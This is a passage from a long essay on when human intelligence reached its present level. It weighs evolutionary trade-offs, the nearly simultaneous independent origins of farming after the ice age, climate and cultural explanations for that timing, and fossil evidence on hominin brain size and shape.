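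In general, though, more intelligent people tend to be healthier. There could still be a trade-off, because comparisons between people can hide one. Families with bigger houses also tend to own more cars because they are richer, even though money spent on a house cannot be spent on a car. Similarly, people with few harmful mutations and a good childhood may be both healthier and more intelligent, even if intelligence has drawbacks.

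The same caution applies to trade-offs between mental abilities. Yudkowsky suggested that giving more brain cells to one ability leaves fewer for the rest, and that being the tribe's best chess player would not have saved someone from a tiger. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so if abilities do compete for brain cells, differences in overall quality between brains must be large enough to hide it.

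Social factors may also have limited intelligence. Friedman points out that an ability is less useful when many others have it, as a long neck is less useful to a giraffe when other giraffes have already eaten the high leaves. The advantage of being more intelligent could then shrink until it no longer outweighed the burden on the body, and intelligence would stop rising even if that burden was quite small. This is plausible for skills that a group needs only a few people to have, but less so for outwitting rivals, where one person's gain makes intelligence more necessary for everybody else. Some people in the debate also wondered whether the very intelligent had trouble getting along with their neighbours, but even if they did, there are too few such people for this to have held back selection near the average.

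### A model in which brains stop growing

To find out where such costs might balance, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles use a computer model that predicts brain size in kilograms. It follows a population of females who reproduce without mating, for simplicity, and works like this:

1. Each female has a brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Energy that goes into growing one of these cannot go into another, and her genes set the shares at each age.
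2. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering ways to get food. An adult's skill is proportional to the size of her brain.
3. A more skilled female gets more energy from her surroundings, but each addition to her skill helps less than the one before.
4. She meets some challenges alone and some with a partner, and others pit her against another individual or another group.
5. Her fertility depends only on how many egg follicles she has close to releasing an egg. Her chance of survival does not depend on her brain.

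A bigger brain therefore has no direct effect on survival or fertility. But skill brings in energy, and under some conditions the mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles. Selection for fertility then produces a larger brain as a by-product.

In the model, brains grow to human size when females face many challenges alone against nature and the benefits of learning diminish slowly, perhaps because a rich culture always offers more worth learning. Cooperation favors smaller brains, since a female can rely on her partner's skill. The model best matches *Homo sapiens* when females face 60% of challenges alone and 30% with a partner, and the other 10% are between groups. With 80% alone and 20% with a partner, it produces the larger brains of Neanderthals.

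Starting from ancestors like *Australopithecus*, the simulated population reaches human brain size in about 250 steps. The researchers count each step as 11,500 years, which makes 2.8 million years in all. Brain size peaks at step 234, about 180,000 years ago, and then falls by around 20 grams. By then, females with slightly smaller brains would leave more descendants, but smaller brains don't evolve because the genes in the model control how females divide their energy, not brain size itself. The population can therefore settle at an equilibrium where brains are slightly bigger than the size that would leave the most descendants.

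A peak 180,000 years ago would fit the view that intelligence levelled off long before farming, but the model is weak evidence for it. The researchers chose the mix of challenges by searching for values that produced the right adult brain and body sizes, so matching those sizes proves little. They chose the length of a step only as an illustration. Some results are also plainly wrong. Simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size far too early, and the simulated brain of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before reaching its final size.

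The model also cannot represent an improvement in intelligence without a change in brain size, because it makes skill proportional to size. It leaves out the build-up of harmful mutations. Its equilibrium lasts only while conditions stay the same. If farming or writing kept learning useful for longer, simulated brain size could start increasing again.

### How to recognise an optimized trait

If the drawbacks of greater intelligence had grown to match its benefits, average intelligence should have been flat for a long time before farming began. Brain size should also have levelled off, if the drawbacks came mainly from size. A steady rise over tens of thousands of years of foraging would be strong evidence against this equilibrium. A modest change after farming began would be weak evidence, because farming altered diets, diseases and group sizes, which may have changed the best level of intelligence.

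If this view is right, a genetic variant that substantially raised intelligence and had no drawback should have spread to everyone by now. The common variants that raise intelligence most should therefore tend to do some harm, perhaps to health, growth or fertility. Variants with tiny effects are weaker evidence, because even harmless ones may be spreading too slowly to have reached everyone.

If people raised intelligence by selecting such variants, most of the gain should then come with a drawback. If the drawback is mental illness, it should appear in the medical records of rich countries. If it is a need for a few dozen more kilocalories a day or a harder birth, it could easily go unnoticed where food is plentiful and caesarean sections are safe, and it might hardly matter there.

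## The case that the ability came long before civilization

People may have been intelligent enough to farm and build cities tens of thousands of years before anyone did. The climate, their small numbers or a lack of knowledge may have held them back. If so, the date of the first farms would be a poor guide to when human intelligence reached its present level.

### Farming began in many places

The main evidence for this view is that peoples with no contact all began farming within a few thousand years of one another. *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) reports at least 11 regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. *Trans–Holocene Bayesian chronology for tree and field crop use from El Gigante* places four of these in the Americas: Mesoamerica (Mexico and its southern neighbours), the Andes, the Amazon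 basin and eastern North America. The table gives rough dates for some of the best-known regions.

| Region | Early crops or animals | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | Wheat, barley, lentils | 11,500 |
| Southern China | Rice | 10,000 |
| Northern China | Millet | 10,000 |
| Mexico | Squash, then maize | 10,000, then 9,000 |
| Andes | Common bean | 10,000–8,000 |
| Indus Valley | Zebu cattle | 8,000–7,500 |
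| Eastern North America | Sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder | 6,000 |

The date for southwest Asia comes from Watkins (2017), *From Pleistocene to Holocene*, and the date for eastern North America comes from Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* The Chinese dates come from *Millet-based crop planting strategies in the Songhua River Region*, the Mexican dates from *Future-Proofing Agriculture*, the Andean date from *Advancing Grain Legumes Domestication and Evolution Studies with Genomics*, and the Indus date from *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*.

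Richerson and colleagues argue that the main centres were independent, since each began with local plants and shows no early trace of crops from elsewhere, and none had farming neighbours at the time. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* describes several parallel attempts, some possibly abandoned, to domesticate millet within northern China alone.

A genetic explanation for this timing would need an unlikely coincidence. The sea covered the land bridge between Siberia and Alaska between 13,000 and 11,000 years ago, so a helpful mutation that appeared in Asia after that had almost no way of reaching the Americas. Gradual changes in many genes could have raised intelligence in each population separately, but all the populations would have had to cross the threshold within 6,000 years of one another. At a gain of 0.0001 SD per generation, intelligence rises only 0.024 SD in that time,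 about a third of an IQ point, so their averages would have had to stay that close through tens of thousands of years of separation. If intelligence was rising 25 times as fast, the averages could have differed by 9 points, and the coincidence would be much less unlikely. But a rise that fast cannot have lasted long, and it would have had to happen on several continents at once.

More likely, people already had the ability when they spread from Africa to the rest of the world, at least 50,000 years ago, and something later allowed them to use it. Chance is a poor explanation for the delay. If farming had been equally likely to begin at any time in the past 50,000 years in each of the seven centres outside the Americas, the probability that it would begin in all seven within the last 12,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. Either conditions changed across the world, or people in many places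 were slowly getting closer to farming.

### A climate too unstable for crops

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible during the last ice age and, in the long run, unavoidable after it ended about 11,600 years ago. They suspect that sudden changes in climate were the main obstacle to farming. Greenland ice shows that temperatures often changed abruptly during the ice age, sometimes for only a decade or two. Seabed sediment off California shows swings of about 8°C in water temperature between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C since the ice age ended.

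Even in the present climate, bad weather destroys roughly 10% of a country's crops. Richerson and colleagues think disasters that now happen once a century might have happened once a decade in the earlier climate. A village that faces a 1 in 100 risk each year has a 61% chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster, but at a 1 in 10 risk the chance is 0.5%. Farmers who depended on one or two crops could not switch to whichever plants were doing well, as foragers could.

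Slower climate changes also mattered, because farming takes a long time to develop. Larson and colleagues report that wheat, barley and rice took about 2,000 to 4,000 years to evolve fully into plants that keep their seeds until harvest. People also had to work out a balanced diet with less meat and reorganise their yearly routine. During the ice age, the local climate and plants would often have changed before they could finish.

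Plants also had less carbon dioxide for photosynthesis. The air contained about 190 parts per million during the ice age, compared with about 250 when it ended. Leaves had more pores to take in enough carbon dioxide, so they lost more water in a climate that was already dry. In two simulations that Richerson and colleagues cite, the land stored 33% and 60% less carbon at the coldest point of the ice age than it did later.

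The Natufians, who lived at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, provide a partial test of the theory. During a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, they settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When cold, unstable conditions returned about 12,900 years ago, they went back to moving from place to place. People in the region began to domesticate the same plants only after the climate settled again. Human genes can hardly have changed much in so short a time, so the climate probably made the difference in this case. Carbon dioxide kept rising through the cold spell, which suggests that the instability was harmful in itself.

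Some archaeologists draw the opposite conclusion and think hardship during the cold spell drove the Natufians to start planting. Richerson and colleagues reply that the ice age had about 15 similar swings, and the earlier ones did not lead to farming anywhere.

In the 2025 debate about gene editing, a critic of the minimum-intelligence argument cited the archaeologist Peter Bellwood's related view that the end of the ice age gave several regions reliable growing seasons at roughly the same time. Bellwood has also studied how established farmers expanded at the expense of neighbouring foragers. Given such expansion, even one lasting success at farming during the ice age should have spread widely enough for archaeologists to notice it.

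*The Ant and the Grasshopper* offers a different climatic explanation, based on the contrast between seasons. Where food was plentiful for part of the year and scarce for the rest, people gained by storing it, which gave them a reason to stay in one place. This could explain why people took up farming even though the first farmers ate less than foragers did.

Climate explains why nobody farmed during the ice age much better than it explains why some people took so long to start afterwards. People in eastern North America began more than 5,000 years after it ended, and those in California and Australia had still not begun when Europeans arrived. Richerson and colleagues list possible causes of delay, such as a shortage of suitable plants, new diseases and slow changes in social customs. In 2014, Larson and colleagues, including Richerson, wrote that social scientists still strongly disagreed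 about why farming began.

An older theory holds that people turned to farming when there were finally too many of them to live by foraging. Richerson and colleagues test it with a standard equation for a population that grows until it fills its land:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the density of people, K is the density that the land can support, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. If a population starts at 1% of K and r is 1% a year, it reaches 99% of K in about 920 years. The time needed to fill the land therefore cannot explain a delay of 30,000 years or more. But small populations could still have contributed to the delay, because people can fill their land and yet be too few to produce and preserve many inventions.

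### Knowledge that nobody could discover alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human technology depends on cumulative culture, which contains far more knowledge than any individual could work out in a lifetime. On this account, two equally intelligent populations could have very different technology if one was larger or better connected, or had been accumulating knowledge for longer.

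Henrich and three co-authors built a computer model of how brains and culture might evolve together. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, start with 50 groups of 10 individuals and follow them for 200,000 generations, which they equate to 5 or 6 million years. Each generation goes through these steps:

1. Individuals inherit a brain size from their parent, with occasional mutations. They also inherit tendencies to learn from others, to learn from adults other than their parent, and to choose the most knowledgeable adults.
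2. They learn, either by themselves or from others. Nobody can know more than their brain can hold.
3. Some of them move to another group.
4. Some die before they can reproduce. A larger brain raises the risk of death and useful knowledge lowers it. An empty brain of size 50 brings a 25% risk, and an empty brain of size 100 brings certain death.
5. The survivors reproduce. More knowledgeable individuals tend to have more offspring, and groups with more knowledge can support more members.

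A bigger brain can hold more knowledge, which in turn helps sustain a bigger brain. Larger groups also have more knowledge to copy, so individuals who learn well from others do better, and what they learn helps the group grow. Under the right conditions, this becomes a runaway process. In simulations of it, individuals end up with so much knowledge that each would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring it alone.

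The most important condition is accurate copying. If each generation keeps 85% of what the previous one knew and adds nothing, only a fifth is left after ten generations. If each generation keeps 99%, nine-tenths is left. When the simulated individuals start with no tendency to learn from others, the runaway process requires almost perfect copying. The process is also more likely if their ancestors were good at learning alone, because then there is something worth copying. It is more likely still if knowledge greatly improves survival and if the most knowledgeable individuals have slightly more offspring than the rest, but not many more.

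The model reproduces some patterns found in real animals. Brain size and group size have a correlation of 0.72 among simulated species that mainly learn from others, compared with published figures of 0.48 to 0.61 for primates. The match is worse for the length of childhood, which has a correlation with brain size of 0.17 in the model and 0.61 in primates, although the two measures of childhood differ. Muthukrishna and colleagues also assumed that bigger brains can hold more knowledge. Their simulation is good evidence that such a runaway process is possible, but much weaker evidence that it happened.

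Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that people could keep accumulating knowledge after the difficulty of birth stopped brains from evolving to be larger, by dividing that knowledge among specialists and teaching it better. This fits the view that people were intelligent enough for civilization long before it began.

But the same feedback is a reason to expect selection to have continued as long as there was more to learn. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, distinguish problems of fixed size from problems that grow because of how a species responds to them, and list the demands of cumulative culture as a possible example of the second kind. If culture is such a problem, it would be surprising for intelligence to level off while culture was still advancing, unless the drawbacks of a better brain grew just as fast. Muthukrishna and colleagues themselves suggest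 that recent changes in brain size may be a sign that humans are not at equilibrium.

### The warm period without farms

*Homo sapiens* lived through an earlier warm period, about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, but archaeologists have found no sign of farming from that time. A defender of the minimum-intelligence argument raised this in the 2025 debate as an objection to the view that only the ice age held people back. If people had reached their present intelligence 200,000 years ago, they had a chance to start farming before the last ice age.

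Richerson and colleagues largely accept this. They think people in that warm period were very likely "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing agriculture. Their theory therefore requires only that people had the ability for the last 30,000 or 40,000 years of the ice age, not for all of the past 200,000 years.

They also examine whether the earlier warm period was suitable for farming. Carbon dioxide was not an obstacle, because it stayed high for about 20,000 years. Antarctic ice shows that the warmth peaked only briefly, whereas temperatures have stayed level for the past 11,600 years. Northern hemisphere records conflict on shorter climate swings. Some suggest an unstable climate, while others suggest a stable one from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago.

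Ten thousand years of stable climate should have been enough for people to take up either farming or the intensive gathering of plants. After the last ice age, people nearly everywhere did so within that time, except in the coldest places and those with the fewest plants. So if the earlier climate really was stable, something else must have been different, such as people's genes, their numbers or what they knew.

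### What could have changed

A modest genetic change could have occurred between 115,000 and 55,000 years ago. That period spans about 2,400 generations, so a gain of 0.0001 SD per generation would add 0.24 SD, or 3.6 IQ points. If this happened before people spread out of Africa, all the later farming peoples would have inherited it, and the same change would not have had to happen separately on several continents.

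One participant in the 2025 debate suggested that a severe fall in population during the ice age might mark a period of stronger selection. Harsh conditions could well have favoured different abilities. But chance has more influence on which genes spread in a small population, so a fall in numbers alone is not a reason to expect higher intelligence.

The first hints of ornaments date from the last warm period, and people at Blombos Cave in South Africa made shell beads and engraved patterns on pieces of ochre more than 70,000 years ago. This evidence counts against the older account that Richerson and colleagues worked from, in which everybody behaved in an archaic way during the last warm period and modern behaviour appeared suddenly much later. A late genetic change would be an attractive explanation for such a sudden shift.

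Technology also changed over a very long time. According to Ben‐Dor and Barkai, the number of steps people took to make a stone tool was almost constant until about 600,000 years ago and then began to rise. The earliest toolmakers moved stone only short distances, but by the coldest part of the last ice age people moved some stone several hundred kilometres. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, likewise argue that the capacity for cumulative culture evolved over several hundred thousand years.

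This makes a single late leap in ability less likely. Ability may still have been rising slowly, or people of constant ability may have been slowly accumulating knowledge. We cannot tell which from the tools, because a more complicated tool can come from a more intelligent maker or from a longer tradition.

Small populations could explain the absence of farming in the previous warm period without any genetic change. Nearly all *Homo sapiens* then lived in or near Africa. By 12,000 years ago, people lived on every continent except Antarctica, so there were many more places where farming could begin. Parts of Africa also took a long time to adopt food production in the present warm period. *The genomics of t'ef and finger millet domestication and spread* describes rock art that suggests herding reached the highlands of northern Ethiopia only about 4,000 years ago, more than 7,000 years after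 the ice age ended. The previous warm period may have ended before farming had time to begin.

Population size may also affect how fast people invent things and how well they remember their inventions. Muthukrishna and colleagues cite research in Oceania that found more complex technology in larger populations. Other researchers doubt that population size explains past changes in culture, and the idea is hard to test for periods when the population is unknown.

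The best-documented difference is in what people knew. Watkins describes people in southwest Asia using more and more heavy grinding stones from 40,000 years ago. By 23,000 years ago, people at Ohalo II, a camp beside the Sea of Galilee, were gathering seeds from up to 120 species of grasses, cereals and legumes. Over the same period the population grew and large game became scarce, so people put more work into plants and small animals. By the time the climate settled, people had been processing wild seeds for nearly 30,000 years. Archaeologists have found no comparable equipment from the last warm period.

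People in the region could also organise large projects before farming was well established. At Göbekli Tepe in southeast Turkey, they put up carved stone pillars up to 5.5 metres tall early in the period when farming was developing. Watkins dates effective farming to at least 2,000 years after people began to cultivate plants. So people did not need to live from farms to have some of the skills associated with civilization.

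Missing knowledge is a good explanation for why people did not farm during the previous warm period, 120,000 years ago, but it doesn't explain why they had not learned more by then. If *Homo sapiens* already had their present ability 300,000 years ago, they had had 180,000 years to learn. Small groups may have kept losing what they learned, or people may have been slightly less able than they are now. Since small populations and missing knowledge could explain the lack of farming without any difference in intelligence, it is only weak evidence that intelligence rose later.

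The case that people could have farmed 50,000 years ago is much stronger than the case for 200,000 years ago. Even if people could have farmed 200,000 years ago, that would not necessarily refute Bostrom, because they could have stayed close to the threshold if intelligence rose very slowly or stopped rising.

### Questions that could separate the three views

The date when farming became possible for people cannot show whether their intelligence was still rising. Biological evidence can help with four questions:

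1. **Were brains still growing when farming began?** Continued growth would suggest that people had become intelligent enough for civilization only recently. If growth stopped long before farming, people may have had the ability for a long time, though intelligence could also have risen without any change in brain size.
2. **Did selection continue to change cognitive ability?** A steady rise among foragers would count against the view that evolution had already optimized intelligence.
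3. **Why do people still differ genetically in intelligence?** The cause could be variants with drawbacks elsewhere in the body, or slightly harmful mutations that selection has failed to remove.
4. **How much could intelligence rise if people had more of the helpful variants that already exist?** Large gains without serious drawbacks would show that human intelligence is far from its biological limit, whether people became able to farm 12,000 years ago or 200,000.

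## Brain size up to the end of the last ice age

Fossil skulls show long periods when brain size changed little, and by 160,000 years ago some people already had brains as large as those of people today. Popular graphs of human evolution often show brain size rising smoothly to the present instead, which would mean that brains were still growing when people began to farm.

### Two periods of growth

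Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls that spans 3.2 million years and comes from the broad line that led to modern people. He compared brain volumes as proportions, because an extra 50 ml is a bigger change for a small brain than for a large one. On this scale, one standard deviation is about 10% of brain size.

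The dates of skulls from the middle of this period are typically uncertain by about 100,000 years, so Gingerich grouped the skulls into bins of that length and averaged each bin. He then looked at how the difference between two bins depends on the time between them:

D = h₀ × Iᵇ

D is the difference in brain size between two bins, in standard deviations, I is the number of generations between them, and h₀ is the typical change in one generation. If brain size stays around the same level, b is close to 0, because skulls far apart in time differ no more than skulls close together. If it changes at random, b is about 0.5, so skulls four times as far apart in time differ by about twice as much. If it grows steadily, b is close to 1. Gingerich tested every stretch of at least five bins and found four phases.

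| Years ago | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | Little change |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | Growth |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million | Little change |
| 0.7 million to 10,000 | Growth |

The boundaries between the stable periods and the periods of growth are blurred. Some stretches that end as recently as 400,000 years ago count as stable, while some that begin 1.1 million years ago count as growth. The pattern also depends on the length of the bins. The two periods of growth look like random change with 50,000-year bins, and the two stable periods look like random change with 200,000-year bins.

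Ben‐Dor and Barkai point out that weak but persistent selection would produce this kind of result. Suppose average brain size rises by 0.0001 SD per generation but also moves up or down at random by 0.01 SD. After 100 generations, the trend has added only 0.01 SD, while the random movements typically add up to 0.1 SD. After 10,000 generations, or 250,000 years, both have reached 1 SD, and from then on the trend is larger. Brain size can therefore seem to change at random over short periods even if it has a clear trend over long ones.

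### Why two rates of change differ a thousandfold

A straight line fitted to all 233 skulls rises by about 13 SD in 127,600 generations, or roughly 0.0001 SD per generation. But when Gingerich used the equation above to estimate the typical change in a single generation, without grouping the skulls into bins, he got 0.15 SD, more than a thousand times as much.

The rates differ because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Brain size could rise in one generation and fall in the next, with hardly any change over 100,000 years. If it had risen by 0.15 SD every generation, it would have grown by the full 13 SD in only 87 generations, or about 2,200 years.

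The figure of 0.15 SD is probably too high for human ancestors. Nobody has measured their brains from one generation to the next, so Gingerich had to extrapolate from skulls that are usually thousands of years apart, with an average of only two or three skulls for each date. Two adults picked at random from the same population typically differ by about 1 SD, so skulls of different ages would differ even if the population had not changed. When he grouped the skulls into 100,000-year bins, the estimate fell to 0.009 SD, and smoothing the bins reduced it to 0.003 SD.

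Still, animals today can change this fast. Gingerich compared his estimate with 814 rates from field studies of living populations, whose median is also about 0.15 SD per generation. Some of those changes may come from diet or other living conditions, but the rates suggest that selection could have enlarged the brain far faster than it did over the long run.

Selection for larger brains must have been very weak on average, according to the equation for the response to selection, R = h² × S. With a heritability (h²) of 0.5, a response (R) of 0.0001 SD requires a selection differential (S) of only 0.0002 SD. For brains of 1,400 ml, the parents' brains would have to be about 0.03 ml larger than the average for their generation. Selection is unlikely to have stayed this weak for three million years. More likely, it was often much stronger but favored larger brains at some times and smaller ones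 at others.

Brain size can therefore be near an evolutionary equilibrium and still be evolving. It may have stayed close to the level where its benefits and drawbacks balanced, while that level slowly rose as people found better food or had more to learn. Brains would then have been near equilibrium at almost any time, even though they grew a great deal over a million years. Their slow growth is also not good evidence that genes could only change slowly. When conditions changed, brain size could probably have adjusted within a few thousand years.

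### Growth within species

Average brain size could have risen without brains growing within any species, if species with larger brains survived and the others died out. *Homo sapiens* might then have had the same brain size throughout its existence.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls to separate changes in brain size within each species over time from differences between species. They allowed for body weight and for how closely the species were related. Because many dates, weights and species labels are uncertain, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values. They found that later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members. After allowing for body weight, they found no further trend from older species to younger ones.

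Brain size also increased faster in the more recent species. It hardly increased in *Australopithecus africanus*, but increased faster in *Homo sapiens* and fastest in Neanderthals. So nothing about *Homo sapiens* as a species kept its brain size fixed. An estimate by Du and colleagues, which Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite, supports this, putting 64–88% of the total increase within lineages.

But the result does not show that brains were still growing at the end of the ice age. Püschel and colleagues fitted a single trend to each species over its whole existence. If *Homo sapiens* brains had grown for the first 150,000 years and then stopped, the trend would still slope upwards.

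### The correction for body size

Elephants have larger brains than people, mainly because they have larger bodies. So researchers often compare a species' brain with the size expected for an animal of its weight. Across mammals, brain weight rises roughly in proportion to body weight to the power of three-quarters. A species 20% heavier than another should then have a brain about 15% larger, even if it is no more intelligent.

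According to the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the brain growth that began with *Homo erectus* about two million years ago at first closely followed growth in body weight. Brain size became more independent of body weight only in the last 500,000 years. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found that brains grew faster and faster relative to bodies in the lineage leading to *Homo sapiens*.

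Most fossil skulls are found without a body. Püschel and colleagues had no body weight for 184 of their 285 skulls, so they assigned each of those a random weight from the known range for its species. This is reasonable for comparing species, but it would tend to hide any link between brain and body size within a species. They found no such link, which may still be right, since the link is weak among living people and another way of filling in the missing weights gave much the same result.

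### Selection or chance

A rise in brain size does not prove that selection favoured larger brains. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, compared six explanations for changes in the skull, including steady selection in one direction, random change, and stabilizing selection around a fixed level. They measured 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones and sorted them into eight groups by species and date. They then scored each explanation on how well it fitted the measurements, with a penalty for complexity.

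In the line leading to *Homo sapiens*, the braincase changed mainly by becoming higher and wider. As an explanation for this, random change received 96% of the support and steady selection 4%. For the overall size of the braincase, stabilizing selection received 84%, random change 16% and steady selection 0.1%. Hubbe and Harvati conclude that steady selection probably played a limited role. They suggest that brains may have grown when a constraint on them, such as a shortage of energy, eased.

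I'm cautious about the result for size because brain volume roughly doubled between early *Homo* and late *Homo sapiens*. That increase, about 7 SD, is hard to reconcile with stabilizing selection around one fixed level. The lineage has only six groups, the earliest with just two skulls, so the penalty for complexity strongly affects which model comes out ahead. Steady selection fitted the main change in shape better before Hubbe and Harvati applied the penalty. They acknowledge that they may have too few groups to test more complicated patterns, such as short bursts of selection. They also acknowledge that they measured the outside of the skull, which includes features like the brow ridge.

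A rough calculation also counts against pure chance. Genetic drift, the random change in how common genetic variants are, typically moves the average of a trait by

√(h² × t / N)

Genetic drift typically changes a trait by about √(h²t/N) SD over t generations, where h² is the trait's heritability and N is the number of breeding adults. With a heritability of 0.5 and 10,000 adults, drift over 127,600 generations would typically change brain size by 2.5 SD. The observed change is about 13 SD, which drift would produce only if the population stayed below about 400 adults for three million years. Selection must therefore have contributed, although it need not have been steady, since selection that keeps changing direction also looks like random change. Selection also need not have favoured large brains in themselves. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero,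 2024) modelled brain growth as a by-product of selection on other traits.

### Neanderthals and two small-brained species

Neanderthals had larger brains than people have today. Tattersall and colleagues give these averages:

| Group | Average volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* before the end of the ice age | 1,499 ml | 29 |
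| *Homo sapiens* today | 1,330 ml | More than 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 512 ml | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 426 ml | 1 |

If Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* both descended from *Homo heidelbergensis*, as many researchers think, Neanderthal brains grew by about 1.4 SD and *Homo sapiens* brains by about 2 SD after the two lineages separated. Their brain sizes ended up only about 6% apart. This is only weak evidence that both were approaching a similar limit, set by food or childbirth, because two lineages that start at the same size and grow at similar rates will stay close together even without a limit.

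Neanderthals never farmed, so a large brain was not enough for civilization. Their not farming may have had little to do with intelligence, because they died out about 40,000 years ago, before the climate settled. Researchers have long used the different shape of the Neanderthal brain to argue that Neanderthals were worse at language, planning or memory. *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the anatomical differences predict a gap in cognitive ability of at most 0.14 SD, or about 2 IQ points. That estimate relies on links between anatomy and ability in living people, which may not have been the same in Neanderthals.

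Two other species kept or evolved small brains while brains elsewhere were growing. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa between 335,000 and 241,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, stood about a metre tall and made stone tools. Gingerich left both species out of his analysis because they were so different from the line leading to modern people. That was sensible for his purpose, but it means his series follows a line chosen because it ended with large brains. Brain growth was not inevitable, and in some places small brains were apparently good enough, or the disadvantages of large ones outweighed the benefits.

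Small brains could also differ from earlier ones in organisation, not just size. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) describes skulls of 465 to 610 ml with impressions of a frontal lobe that resembles the human one in an area used for speech and toolmaking. Some researchers also think *Homo naledi* buried its dead, but others strongly dispute this. The frontal lobe is better evidence than the burial claim that the brain's organisation can change without much growth, although its shape alone cannot show how intelligent *Homo naledi* was.

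### A rounder brain

The *Homo sapiens* braincase changed shape after its size had reached the modern range. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) used X-ray scans to reconstruct the inside of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls. The oldest, from Jebel Irhoud, are long and low, but they already had volumes of around 1,400 ml about 300,000 years ago, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently*. The braincase gradually became rounder, and only skulls less than 35,000 years old have the fully modern shape.

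The rounding comes mainly from two areas. One is the parietal region, towards the top and back of the brain, which helps with attention, memory and tool use. The other is the cerebellum, at the lower back, which helps with movement and language. In people today, the round shape develops within a few months around birth, when the brain is making many of its connections. Neubauer and colleagues therefore suspect that the brain's organisation kept evolving until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. If this made people more intelligent, intelligence was still rising long after brain size reached modern levels.

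Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, argue that the braincase changed shape because of changes in the face rather than the brain. The brain almost stops growing at about age 5 or 6, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. If early people's brains had a different shape, the difference should already be visible in children. The team examined the skulls of three children from Herto in Ethiopia and from Qafzeh and Skhul in Israel, who lived between about 160,000 and 100,000 years ago. The insides of these skulls did not differ significantly from those of living children, but those of early adults did differ from those of living adults. Early people had larger faces, which could have pulled the adult braincase into a longer shape.

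In the essay *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, Neubauer had already rejected a similar explanation, arguing that modern faces and large brains both appeared long before the rounding began. But the faces at Herto, though modern in form, were still much larger than those of living people. The three children are good evidence against a large change in the brain, but a small change could easily go unnoticed in so few. The rounding is therefore a possible but unreliable sign of rising intelligence.

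### Had brains stopped growing before farming?

Gingerich's last period of growth ends 10,000 years ago because his fossil series ends there, and he did not show that growth continued until then. His final bin combines all the skulls from the last 100,000 years of the series. If brains grew from about 960 ml, the average for *Homo erectus*, to 1,499 ml during this last period, the rate was roughly 0.00016 SD per generation. If growth at that rate had stopped 50,000 years ago instead of continuing to the end, the final bin's average would be only about 9 ml lower. Even a pause of 300,000 years would fill only three bins, too few for his test, which needs at least five.

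There are too few skulls for narrower bins to help much. At the same rate, brains would have grown by about 0.24 SD, or 36 ml, between 50,000 and 12,000 years ago. Researchers would need more than 250 skulls from each date to detect a difference that small reliably. Tattersall and colleagues list 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls for the whole period before the end of the ice age.

Other researchers have placed the last burst of growth at very different times. *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence* (Petersen, 2023) describes very sharp growth between 700,000 and 300,000 years ago, after almost a million years with little change. Weber, using 193 skulls, estimated that growth sped up about 113,000 years ago, but the change could have come at any time in the last 240,000 years or so. Weber also grouped Neanderthals with *Homo sapiens*, so the result does not show how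 brain size changed in *Homo sapiens* alone.

The early *Homo sapiens* skulls are more informative. The volume of 1,400 ml at Jebel Irhoud is about 0.7 SD below the later ice age average, and roughly a quarter of people in any population are at least that far below average. So the skulls are consistent with either no growth or some growth in the last 300,000 years. Even if the average had then been one SD lower than today's, about five skulls in six would still fall within the normal modern range. The evidence against later growth is stronger for 160,000 to 100,000 years ago, since Zollikofer and colleagues found that the people of Herto, Qafzeh and Skhul had brains at the upper end of the range for living people.

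Brain size had therefore probably reached or passed its present average at least 100,000 years before farming. It may have grown slightly after that, though there is no good evidence of this, and at some point it began to fall. This counts against the idea that people started farming because their brains had just become large enough, and it fits an equilibrium in brain size better than continued growth. Intelligence could still have risen without any change in brain size.

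## Brain size since the ice age, and how far size tracks intelligence

Most researchers who have compared skulls from the last 30,000 years find that human brains have shrunk. The anthropologist Maciej Henneberg collected measurements of more than 14,000 skulls from the last 15,000 years. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* (2020), which he wrote with Saniotis, Grantham and colleagues, puts the decrease at about 10%, or 100–150 ml, in the last 10,000 years. This decrease, roughly one standard deviation, happened while people were taking up farming and building the first cities.

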